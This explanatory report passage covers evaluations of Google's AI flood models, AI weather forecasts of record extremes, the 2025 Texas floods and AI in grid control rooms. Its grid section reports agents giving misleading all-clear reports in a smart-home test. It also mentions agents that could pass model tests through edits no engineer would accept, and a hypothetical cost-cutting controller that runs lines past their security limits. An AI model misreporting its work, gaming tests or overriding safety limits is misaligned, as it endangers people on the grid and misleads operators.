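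The 100-year results have another weakness under both sets of rules. The gauge records average about 27 years, so the researchers had to estimate the 100-year flow by fitting a curve to smaller floods. Error in that estimate can partly determine whether a river falls short of the threshold or exceeds it.

People living by the river may also have received an alert for a flood that counts as a miss at the 100-year level, for example if the model predicted a 30-year flood and a 100-year flood arrived. Li and colleagues anticipate this argument and reply that the size of the flood affects whom to evacuate first and where to send emergency crews. They add that aid plans in countries such as Zambia use 20-year floods as a trigger, which is already beyond the range that Nearing and colleagues scored. These are good reasons to test larger floods, but they don't establish how many of the 94 missed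 floods came with no warning at all, which matters more for public safety than whether the model predicted the right category.

The low scores that Li and colleagues re-examined came from models that had not trained on the gauge in question. The scores are therefore direct evidence about ungauged rivers, and they count against Google's main claim. But they do not show how the model performs where it has learned from local data, which weakens Li and colleagues' argument that a model that fails on rivers with gauges has little hope on rivers without them.

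Even under the original rules, with the two-day window and separate thresholds, the model failed to identify 86% of 100-year floods as such, and 83% of its 100-year flood warnings were wrong. Nearing and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the model improved on the best global system for floods with return periods of up to ten years, but not the claim that it is reliable for extreme floods.

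Google's researchers have seen the criticism, since Li and colleagues thank them for comments on an earlier draft. *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, an earlier conference abstract by the same critics (Razavi, Li and colleagues, 2025), was harsher, describing "multiple critical flaws" that misleadingly inflated the model's skill. In the journal article, Li and colleagues accept that modelled thresholds can be legitimate in some contexts and ask developers to also report results with measured thresholds.

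### Version 2

Li and colleagues measured 6% recall and 1% precision for version 1 of Google's model. An upgraded model now produces Flood Hub's river forecasts, according to Nearing and Cohen in the Google post *The next chapter in flood resilience*, so those figures don't measure the current system's performance.

Version 2 of Google's flood forecasting model has a new design that works better when one of its weather data sources is unavailable. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* reports that Google also increased the number of gauges in the training data from 5,680 to nearly 16,000. Google added rain and temperature forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind.

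Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, evaluated the new version in a preprint. They tested it on about 1,220 basins (1,223 in the abstract and 1,222 in the main text), using the years 2016 to 2023. Their main measure was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the model's errors with those of someone who predicts the river's average flow every day:

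NSE = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between measured flow and average flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting the average scores 0. For the current day, version 2's median score was 0.83 on rivers whose gauges it had trained on, and its scores were typically 0.12 lower when it had not seen the gauge. Seven days ahead, its median was 0.64 for gauged rivers. For ungauged rivers it was 0.48, an improvement on version 1's 0.37. Version 2 also beat two other global systems, GloFAS and GEOGLOWS.

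Version 2 adds six days of useful forecast in gauged basins and one day in ungauged basins. The six-day figure means that version 2's forecast six days ahead was statistically no worse than version 1's estimate for the current day. This does not prove that the two are equally accurate, but with more than 1,200 basins, the test would probably have detected a large difference. The one-day gain is much smaller, but it is more relevant to countries with few gauges.

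Cohen and colleagues also measured the effect of GraphCast separately. Without it, the new design and extra training data improved the scores in gauged basins but not in ungauged ones. GraphCast accounted for most of the gain on ungauged rivers, especially several days ahead. It also made the predicted flows vary less than they should, which fits a known tendency of AI weather models to smooth out extremes. The timing of rises and falls improved, but the predicted peaks may be too low.

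*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does not report how often the model catches a flood or raises a false alarm, which was the main complaint in the preprint's open review. Both referees, Dai Yamazaki and Wenzhong Li, objected that scores for daily flow are of little use for judging flood warnings. Li, who was not part of the earlier reassessment, wrote that emergency services care about the height and time of the peak. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, pointed out that Nearing and colleagues had at least scored one- to ten-year floods, so the evaluation of version 2 was a step backwards in this respect.

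Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) squares the errors, so a badly wrong peak lowers the score far more than a slightly wrong dry day. But a model that follows the seasons well can still have a high score while predicting that every flood will peak just below the warning threshold.

The missing scores would not be hard to produce. Eight years of data from 1,222 basins should contain nearly a thousand ten-year floods and about a hundred 100-year floods. Neighbouring rivers often flood together, so the number of independent tests is smaller. Google has already published the model's output, and Konold and Schulz thought most of the analyses they suggested were feasible with what it had released.

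Yamazaki raised a separate doubt about the six-day gain. Version 2's training data may have included rivers that were missing from version 1's. If so, part of the gain came from adding local records rather than from a better model, and that part would not carry over to rivers that still have no gauge. He asked for separate results for the added rivers.

Google's authors had not replied in the discussion as of its last comment, on June 15, 2026. A week earlier, the journal's executive editor had told them that the paper could not go forward until they moved their code and data to a permanent archive. This requirement concerns record-keeping, not the quality of the forecasts.

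Google has done more to address the criticism that AI flood models are tested against weaker models. Nearing and Cohen report that, in tests with the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, the AI model's forecasts were comparable in quality to those of traditional, locally tuned models. Their post gives no figures, and Czechia has far better river records than most of the countries that depend on Flood Hub. But a national agency tested the model in its own forecasting software, which is the kind of comparison Li and colleagues asked for.

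Owen's *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting* describes a US study that compared several machine-learning models, not including Google's, with the system that forecasters run at the federal river forecast centre for California and Nevada. The forecasters' system was generally better at predicting flood peaks, especially at longer lead times. The machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead times grew. An AI model that outperforms a global system can therefore still be worse than what a well-staffed local office already has, which is a reason to make more such comparisons.

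The strict scores do not apply to version 2, but the criticism behind them still does. Google replaced the model behind a public warning service and published an evaluation that omits the rates of missed floods and false alarms. Version 2 is very likely better than version 1 overall, but how much better it is at warning of dangerous floods is still unknown. Google advises *Flood Hub* visitors that the conditions shown are approximate and that they should check official sources. That advice is hard to follow in places with few official forecasts, though even an imperfect warning may be better than none.

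### Flash floods and the news

In March 2026 Google added a separate model for flash floods in cities. It is harder to train a model on these than on river floods, because they often happen far from any gauge and no one has kept a worldwide record of them. The largest list that Google mentions, from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), has about 10,000 entries and focuses on high-impact disasters.

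Google compiled its own record of floods, Groundsource, from news reports. It collected reports in 80 languages, translated them into English and used its language model Gemini to pick out the floods (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026, *Introducing Groundsource*). Gemini had to separate reports of actual floods from articles about warnings or policy, work out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identify the neighbourhood or street where each flood happened. Groundsource lists 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000.

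When the researchers checked a sample of Groundsource entries by hand, 60% had both the right place and the right time. In total, 82% were close enough to be useful, for example with the right district or a date within one day of the peak. Groundsource also contained between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026, so it seems to miss few of them.

The flash-flood model uses the past week's weather, the forecast for the next 24 hours, and facts about the area such as how built-up it is and how well the soil absorbs water. It gives the probability of a flash flood in each square of 20 by 20 kilometres. Because a square that size can hold a large part of a city, emergency services can use an alert to get ready but not to decide which underpass to close.

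Zlydenko and Cohen measured precision against Groundsource and recall against GDACS. This was a sensible use of two flawed records, but the two figures therefore describe different sets of floods. The recall figure covers floods with a serious impact and may be a poor guide to recall for smaller floods, which can still drown someone in a car.

They also scored the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings the same way, and got a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. At those rates, the service would catch 22 of every 100 floods and issue about 50 warnings in all. They report that Google's model achieves similar results in many of the countries that floods hit most often, without the radar and local experts that the US service relies on.

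This is encouraging for countries that have neither, but the comparison is rough. The Weather Service designs its warnings for particular places over short periods, and Google converted them to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour windows before scoring them. Some of the apparent misses and false alarms may come from that conversion or from errors in the news data. The 22% and 44% are useful for comparing the two systems on this test, but they aren't a reliable measure of how well the Weather Service's warnings perform.

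A correct alert can be counted as a false alarm if no newspaper reported the flood. Google's researchers therefore examined a random sample of 100 alerts from each continent by hand, and found that many of the supposed false alarms had been real floods. They concluded that the model's true precision is higher than the raw figures, but they do not give a corrected figure in the launch post.

Because the audit started from alerts, it could find floods that the model had predicted and the news had missed, but not floods that both had missed. Counting those would lower recall. They are most likely in poor districts with few reporters, where the model has also had the least data to learn from.

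Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes the model as a beta that predicts only floods caused by weather, so it would give no warning of a dam or levee failure. It covers only areas with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, because news reports are denser there, and this leaves out much of the countryside.

Zlydenko and Cohen excluded countries with fewer than ten floods in the reference data from their accuracy maps, because one or two events would change the score substantially. They acknowledge that the model's accuracy is hard to estimate in many African countries because there is so little independent flood data. A national agency in one of those countries could start to fill the gap by logging every alert and sending someone to check whether the streets had flooded, including on days when the model had predicted no flood.

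## Why do AI weather models struggle with record-breaking events?

Errors in rain forecasts carry over into the flood models that use them, and Google's river model gets some of its rain data from the AI weather model GraphCast. In the past few years, AI weather models have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on average accuracy. But warnings matter most on the few days that break records, and the first AI models did worse than physics-based models on those days. Newer AI models have caught up on heat, but they still tend to underestimate the peak winds of tropical cyclones. There is little evidence on how well they forecast extreme rain.

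A model's average error hides poor forecasts of records because records are so rare. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted 162,751 local heat records on land in 2020, about one in every 1,100 of the temperatures in its test. If a model's typical error were 1.5°C but it missed every one of those records by 5°C, its overall error would rise only to 1.51°C.

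### How a learned model misses a record

The equations in a physics-based model don't change when weather passes a historical record. An AI model learns from about four decades of past weather, which contain few examples near a place's record and none beyond it. Sometimes examples from other places make up for this. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, and Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

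Many early AI weather models struggle with record-breaking events partly because they learned by minimising squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will reach either 36°C or 44°C, with equal probability, and the local record is 42°C. A forecast of 40°C has an expected squared error of 16, while a forecast of 44°C has one of 32. The model therefore learns to predict 40°C, which is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it.

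The same incentive leads models to blur their rain forecasts. If a model predicts a sharp storm one valley away from where it falls, it is penalized twice, once for predicting rain in the valley that stayed dry and once for missing it in the valley that flooded. A forecast of faint rain over both valleys scores better. Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, describe this "double penalty" as a reason that AI rain forecasts underestimate extremes.

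Some river models also have an upper limit on the flow they can predict because of how the network is built. An LSTM, the kind of network in the first version of Google's river model, passes its internal values through functions that flatten out as their inputs grow. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss river basins and calculated that it could never predict more than 73 millimetres of flow a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole basin. The largest flood in the training data was 183 millimetres, so the network could not reproduce some of the floods it had trained on.

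They then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with artificial storms up to the 300-year size. As the storms grew, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of the rain would reach the river. In reality, that share usually rises because soaked soil can't absorb much more. The flattening functions only partly explained the error. The network's gates, which control how much new information enters its memory, also kept the extreme rain out. A larger network and more varied training data helped but did not reliably fix the problem. The 73-millimetre limit applies to one small network and is not a precise estimate for Flood Hub, whose poor scores on 100-year floods could have several causes.

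Hybrid models are a promising remedy. They use a neural network to set the parameters in equations for how water moves through soil and rivers. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a pure LSTM on US rivers. For floods of at least the 100-year size, the LSTM's typical error in the height of the peak flow was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. But the LSTM scored slightly higher on Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, at 0.726 against 0.710, so a utility choosing by that score would have picked the model that was worse at large floods.

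The two models used different historical weather data, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from better rain measurements. Yang and colleagues also ran the hybrid on past weather instead of forecasts, which removes the largest source of error in predicting a real flash flood.

### AI models against HRES

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of how early AI weather models handle record-breaking weather. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each quarter-degree square of land outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in each calendar month between 1979 and 2017. A value from 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if it went beyond these extremes, so an unusually warm January day could qualify. Besides the heat records, 2020 had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

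The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and real-time versions of the first two, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model run by ECMWF, Europe's weather forecasting centre. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, though Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the shortest forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

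The AI forecasts erred towards ordinary weather. They were too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind, and they predicted too few records overall. Two days ahead, their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if forecasts for each place were loosely capped near the old record. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so agreement among three of them is less reassuring than agreement among three independent forecasts.

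This is good evidence about the models tested, but it has two important limits for flood warning. All the models were *deterministic*, meaning they give a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. The test also left out rain because ERA5's rain data have large regional biases, so it includes no flood events.

The straight-line growth in error is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that a perfect forecast of the average would show it too. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts an average of 38°C across many different days, with actual temperatures varying by a few degrees. The forecast will look three degrees too low on the days that reached 41°C and five degrees too low on the days that reached 43°C, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

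Because selecting extreme outcomes can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still performed better. For temperature, however, the result depends on which dataset researchers treat as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 test on a coarser grid, the AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records measured against ERA5, but HRES did better when they used its own starting conditions as the truth. On the wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so the finding on wind is more robust than the one on heat.

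### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop, so they no longer have to predict a compromise between the possibilities. Zhang and colleagues still expected these models to struggle with record-breaking events, because they learn from the same historical weather as older models.

That prediction has mostly failed for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles.

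Much of that gap was a correctable bias. A simple statistical adjustment, of the kind many weather services apply, cut the physics ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. The AI ensembles still did better than the adjusted forecasts on scores that also penalise false alarms. Their lead over the unadjusted physics ensemble was smaller at weather stations, where 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

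Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that their advantage over the physics ensemble on heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. Two days ahead, they scored 18% to 34% better at the record itself and 55% to 62% better at a threshold far beyond it. Although this looks like the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, most of the gain at the higher threshold came from fewer false alarms, since the physics ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. Only 28 readings in the whole year passed that threshold, and WeatherNext 2's forecasts for them were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. A health service that mainly fears missing a heatwave should consider this, although 28 readings are too few for a firm conclusion.

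Wind is still a weakness for AI models. The smallest of the four scored 29% worse than the physics ensemble on wind records two days ahead, while the other three scored 16% to 19% better. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better forecasts of the storm's position for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. The model also tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference. A power company using the AI forecast would be more likely to send repair crews to the right district, but also more likely to underestimate how many crews it needs.

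### The Texas floods of July 2025

In the early hours of July 4, 2025, 6.5 inches of rain fell in three hours at Hunt, Texas, according to NASA's *Tracking Weather Extremes*. The Guadalupe River rose from low flow to a destructive crest within hours. The Kerr County Lead reported that the flood killed 119 people in Kerr County, 28 of them at Camp Mystic, a summer camp.

Global AI models failed to forecast the July 2025 Texas floods. Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods* reported that the best guidance came from physics-based models built for local forecasts, including NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), and that global models, both AI and physics-based, were far less accurate. Climavision's *2025 July TX Flooding Event HIRES and Global* (2025) disputes part of this. It says the company's global AI model showed 3 to 4 inches of rain for the area on June 28,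 when other global models showed about an inch or none. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the amount was still far too low.

Even the best guidance was poor. Sener and colleagues found that an HRRR run from 1 p.m. on July 3 substantially underpredicted the rain and HRRR's forecasts got worse as the flood approached. A group of similar models gave some indication of heavy rain but put it in the wrong place.

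Sener and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, also ran their own AI model, FitzRoy, on the data available before the flood. To avoid blur, they had first trained it to generate realistic rain patterns and then rewarded the patterns that best matched what fell. FitzRoy signalled extreme rain in the right area 18 to 20 hours ahead. This result is encouraging, but they ran the test after the flood and chose which disasters to show. Across their whole test period, FitzRoy predicted heavy rain only slightly more often than it occurred, which suggests that it does not constantly forecast disaster. However, rain as extreme as the Texas storm's is too rare for that check to cover.

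A month after the Texas floods, Hong Kong had record rain that global AI models signalled about a week ahead. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) attributes this early signal to the large-scale weather patterns behind the storm. In Texas, clusters of storms kept forming over the same small area, and a global model's grid is too coarse to show this. How well these models forecast an event can therefore depend as much on the size of the area it affects as on how rare it is.

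The public forecasts in Texas mentioned flooding but underestimated it. On July 2, the Weather Service's national centre gave at least a 15% chance of flash flooding within 25 miles of any point in the area, according to the University of Maryland. The local office issued a flood watch the next afternoon. Its forecasts that evening warned of at most 5 to 7 inches of rain, the Daily Herald reported, but 10 to 15 inches fell in parts of Kerr County.

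The first warning to set off mobile phones in Kerr County came at 1:14 a.m., according to California Insider's *How Weather Conditions Caused the Deadly Flash Floods in Texas*. ABC17 News reported that the Weather Service's preliminary estimate of the lead time for its flash flood warnings was more than three hours. A meteorologist interviewed in PBS's *Meteorologist breaks down storm system behind historic Texas flooding* said that "the warnings were good" and "the forecasts were flawed", and that the local office had extra staff on that night.

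Many people never got a warning they could act on. *Record Rain, Failed Systems, and Lives Lost in the Texas Hill Country* describes a county that had no sirens and sent its own alerts through a service residents had to sign up for. Officials first used the federal system that reaches every phone well after the flood had begun. According to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon*, a 7:10 p.m. bulletin also used the word "concerning", which meteorologists would read as a serious warning but a camp director might not.

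A better rain forecast could have made the problems with the sirens and phone alerts matter less, though it would not have fixed them. A clear forecast on the morning of July 3 would have let people leave in daylight, while they were awake. This is the best argument for using a model like FitzRoy soon, but it depends on someone acting on the forecast before any rain falls.

### NOAA's AI models

NOAA put its global AI models into operation in December 2025. The main one, AIGFS, is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own data. NOAA reported at launch that AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing power of the GFS, its physics-based counterpart. AIGFS is better than the GFS at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones several days ahead, but worse at predicting their intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues found the same pattern in other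 AI models.

NOAA also runs an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts, which in early tests stayed accurate 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based ensemble. A third system combines those 31 forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and NOAA found that it performed better than either set alone on most measures.

Because NOAA still runs its physics-based models, forecasters can catch some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. If the GFS predicts a record and AIGFS predicts an ordinary hot day, forecasters can investigate the difference before the public forecast goes out. The AI models also depend on the physics-based ones. Most start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system produces, and FitzRoy uses GFS forecasts as input. An agency that shut down its physics-based models to save money would lose some of the inputs its AI models use.

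Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one doesn't reveal errors that both share. Global models of both kinds forecast the Texas rain poorly, so AIGFS and the GFS could well have agreed on a total that was far too low. To catch that, forecasters would have needed local high-resolution models, radar and enough time to look at them.

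## What can go wrong when AI helps to balance a power grid?

Grid operators use weather forecasts to predict how much solar and wind power to expect and how much electricity people will use for heating or cooling. This forecasting is the only well-established use of AI in grid balancing. Language models help staff read alarms and outage reports in pilots and demonstrations, and AI agents have so far chosen which switches to operate by themselves only in simulators. The failures possible today therefore mostly start with a wrong forecast. The risk of wrong advice from language models or wrong actions by agents depends on which systems operators install next.

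### What control rooms use in 2026

PJM (2024), a large grid operator in the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". Two years later, AI has spread mainly in supporting roles. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI.

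New York's Public Service Commission decided in September 2026 that utilities must report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the commission regards the growing use of AI as a new risk to critical infrastructure.

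Language-model tools are at an earlier stage. In 2025, CAISO announced a pilot of a tool that helps staff go through outage reports. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, has built aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), anyone can try it on a demonstration site, parts of which EPRI labels "early stage".

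EPRI, which developed aLLarMa, keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (statements the model makes up), but it gives no error rate to support this claim. The separation could plausibly stop the model from inventing an alarm, but the model could still explain a real alarm wrongly. In 2026 EPRI added "basic suggested actions", so aLLarMa now recommends actions as well as explaining alarms.

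NREL, a US national laboratory, set out a similar idea in a 2024 report on generative AI for grid operations, a research tool called eGridGPT. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the same laboratory, now called NLR, lists habits that help organisations avoid disasters, including a reluctance to oversimplify and respect for specialist knowledge. A tool that condenses hundreds of alarms into a paragraph has to simplify, so its value depends on what it leaves out. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to support operators in real time, so more such tools are likely.

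Stewart and colleagues argue in their consequence assessment that the acceptable amount of automation depends on how bad a failure would be. Software that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while software that decides by itself to open a breaker may need a conventional backup system and a way for people to take over. By that standard, operators have mostly started with appropriate uses. But the consequences of a bad forecast can grow over time, because an operator that trusts its forecast may buy less protection against errors.

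### A forecast error larger than the reserve

That protection is called *reserve*, which is capacity that an operator pays to keep ready in case supply falls short. If the operator sizes its reserve from past forecast errors, a more accurate forecast allows a smaller reserve. This saves money but can also create a new risk, as some illustrative numbers show.

An operator expects 1,600 megawatts (MW) of solar power at 4 p.m. The errors in its old forecast have a standard deviation of 300 MW, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than that. The operator holds twice that, 600 MW, in reserve. It then switches to an AI forecast with a standard deviation of 200 MW and cuts the reserve to 400 MW. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of running short is about 2% with either forecast, and the operator no longer pays for 200 MW of reserve.

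One afternoon, wildfire smoke drifts over the solar farms, and neither forecast accounts for it. Output is 1,050 MW, 550 MW below both forecasts.

1. The old reserve of 600 MW would have covered the gap with 50 MW to spare. The new reserve of 400 MW leaves the operator 150 MW short.
2. The operator takes the missing 150 MW from a separate 500 MW reserve, which it keeps in case its largest power station fails. Nobody loses power.
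3. The largest power station, producing 500 MW, then fails. Only 350 MW of its backup is left, so the operator has to import 150 MW or disconnect customers who are using that much.

The AI forecast was better on average and no worse on the smoky afternoon, but the grid was less safe because the operator had cut the reserve based on average accuracy. A trial of a few weeks would probably include no smoke, so it would not reveal the problem. Keeping the old reserve for the first year would delay the savings but avoid most of the danger. AI can also reduce the risk if it forecasts a range of outcomes, because the operator can then buy more reserve on days when the range is wide.

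Forecast errors happen every day on working grids, and reserve capacity normally absorbs them. A power cut caused by an operator trusting an AI forecast too much is a projected risk rather than an observed one.

### A plausible but wrong recommendation

Suppose a fault cuts off a neighbourhood, and an AI assistant recommends closing a switch to supply it from a second line. The recommendation includes the right switch and customers but omits the fact that the second line is already close to its limit. A busy control room operator approves it. The second line overloads and its protection disconnects it, leaving two neighbourhoods without power.

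*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested language models on simulated faults of this kind. Each model could request sensor readings, customer calls and crew inspections, some of which were missing or wrong, and then choose which switches to operate. A score of 0 meant the model matched the best plan the researchers had found, and 1 meant it did no better than leaving the network alone.

All five models had a median score of 0, so at least half of each model's runs matched the best plan. But the worst 5% of runs scored 0.81 or higher for the best model, and 1 for two of the others. A short trial could easily mislead an operator, because a test on ten unrelated faults would have about a 60% chance of including none of those worst runs.

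Before carrying out any proposal to connect a new supply route, a separate program checked it against the physics of the network. Across all the experiments, this check and the other rules blocked 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. More than half of the unsafe actions would have overloaded equipment. In the main test, the models made about one unsafe proposal for every five or six runs, and only the check kept these proposals from taking effect.

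Subrahmanyam and Choudhary used small open models that a utility could run on its own computers. Much stronger models exist, but a utility would still need a reason to choose the small ones over conventional software. With noisy data, two conventional methods had average scores of 0.054 and 0.060, while the best language model scored 0.089.

Stronger models do very well on compact engineering problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task, such as setting protective relays and scheduling a small grid, and checked every answer by recalculating the physics. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave workable answers to 40 of the 41 public tasks and to all 41 in a fresh set that it could not have memorised.

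Cheaper models made more mistakes, with average scores between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. The software around the model also affected scores. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one setup and 0.44 in another, so a utility cannot rely on a test of the model alone. One model calculated a fault current (the surge through a short circuit) that was a thousand times too small. An engineer who chose a circuit breaker from that figure would install one far too weak to interrupt the real current.

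In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten possible short circuits and asked them to pick the three most dangerous, simulate them and test remedies. The agents could also look up similar past cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not operate the simulator, and less because they misjudged the danger.

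A typical run took about six to twelve minutes, depending on the model. That is quick for an engineering study but too slow to run a new study in every five-minute dispatch cycle.

The agents did much worse when they had more possibilities to search. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test network with 46 lines and transformers, which can fail in 1,035 pairs. Each agent could check 80 pairs with an exact calculation and had to report the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. The researchers repeated the test under eight sets of operating conditions.

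| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did better than chance but clearly worse than a simple rule based on how heavily the lines were loaded. Its results varied greatly between operating conditions. It usually found at least one very severe pair, so its report could look thorough even though it missed most of the dangerous cases. Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for treating an unsafe case as secure without a calculation to support it. An engineer who assumes that every pair missing from the list is safe would make this mistake.

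The agents could also have tried to reduce the overloads by changing power stations' output. No language model tried this, while a conventional script reduced the severity of the overloads by about 8%.

The results on these benchmarks probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models, since GPT-5.5 was tested on all three. It did well when there were few options or a standard method to follow, and poorly when it had to decide where to look, which a real emergency can require. Newer models may do better, and a fair test would compare them with the same simple rule.

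AI systems also had substantial error rates in tests of other grid work. In *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 300 questions about the condition of grid equipment, using synthetic records. The best model answered 74.2% correctly. An agent described in *Grid-Mind* (2026), which studies the effects of new grid connections, chose the right tool in 84% of 50 test scenarios.

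Some wrong outputs look like routine reports that all is well. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to prepare a simulated home for a power cut. One agent received a warning of a four-hour outage and reported, "Nothing was wrong. No fixes were needed." Another relied on its own notes instead of the device history and described a car charger as intentionally off. The stakes in a single home are low, but an operator in a grid control room would have little reason to investigate a similar report.

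All these results come from simulations or synthetic data. Trashchenkov describes the use of agents in power-system analysis as "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed". Harm to a real grid from a language model's recommendation is therefore still a projection, though the errors that could cause it are well documented.

### Cheaper electricity with less margin for failure

Operators usually try to run a grid so that it can lose any one line or power station without overloading the rest. This *security margin* costs money every day but helps only when something fails. An AI system with the goal of cutting costs could therefore learn to run the grid without it.

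Suppose two parallel lines carry cheap electricity into a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, its flow moves to the other, so the safe total is 1,000 MW. Sending 1,800 MW would load each line to only 90% of its limit, so both would look fine on a screen. If the extra 800 MW is $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than local generation, it saves $16,000 an hour. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 180% of its limit and will soon disconnect too.

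A learned controller needs a penalty for causing that blackout. Suppose its designers set the penalty at $100 million and expect a line failure once every 10,000 hours. The expected penalty is then $10,000 an hour, less than the $16,000 saving, so the controller scores best by running the lines too full. It is following its objective correctly, but the penalty is too low.

A short training period makes this worse. If the controller trains on 2,000 simulated hours with failures at their normal rate, there is about an 80% chance that no failure occurs during training. Designers can avoid this by simulating failures more often and by making the security limit a rule that no saving can override. Conventional dispatch software already treats such limits as constraints, and either never violates them or does so only at a very high penalty price.

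A benchmark can also leave out part of what keeps a grid secure. Mylonas and colleagues score overloads but not voltage, and they warn that their test does not replace a full security analysis. Training an agent on that score alone would not penalize it for letting voltages go outside their limits.

EPRI has run a competition for AI that speeds up decisions about which power stations to run. It used data from the Irish grid and ranked entries by accuracy on a leaderboard. A schedule could be 99% accurate and still switch off the one station that a region needs if a line fails.

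In a separate task, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues had agents repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant. They guarded against shortcuts by letting the agents change only four control settings, because such a model can pass its tests after an edit that no engineer would accept. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. This is good evidence that agents can tune equipment models under tight restrictions, but it doesn't show how they would behave with unrestricted access.

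Because grid operators have mostly kept AI in advisory roles, a learned controller that gives up security to save money is also a projection.

### Several operators making the same mistake

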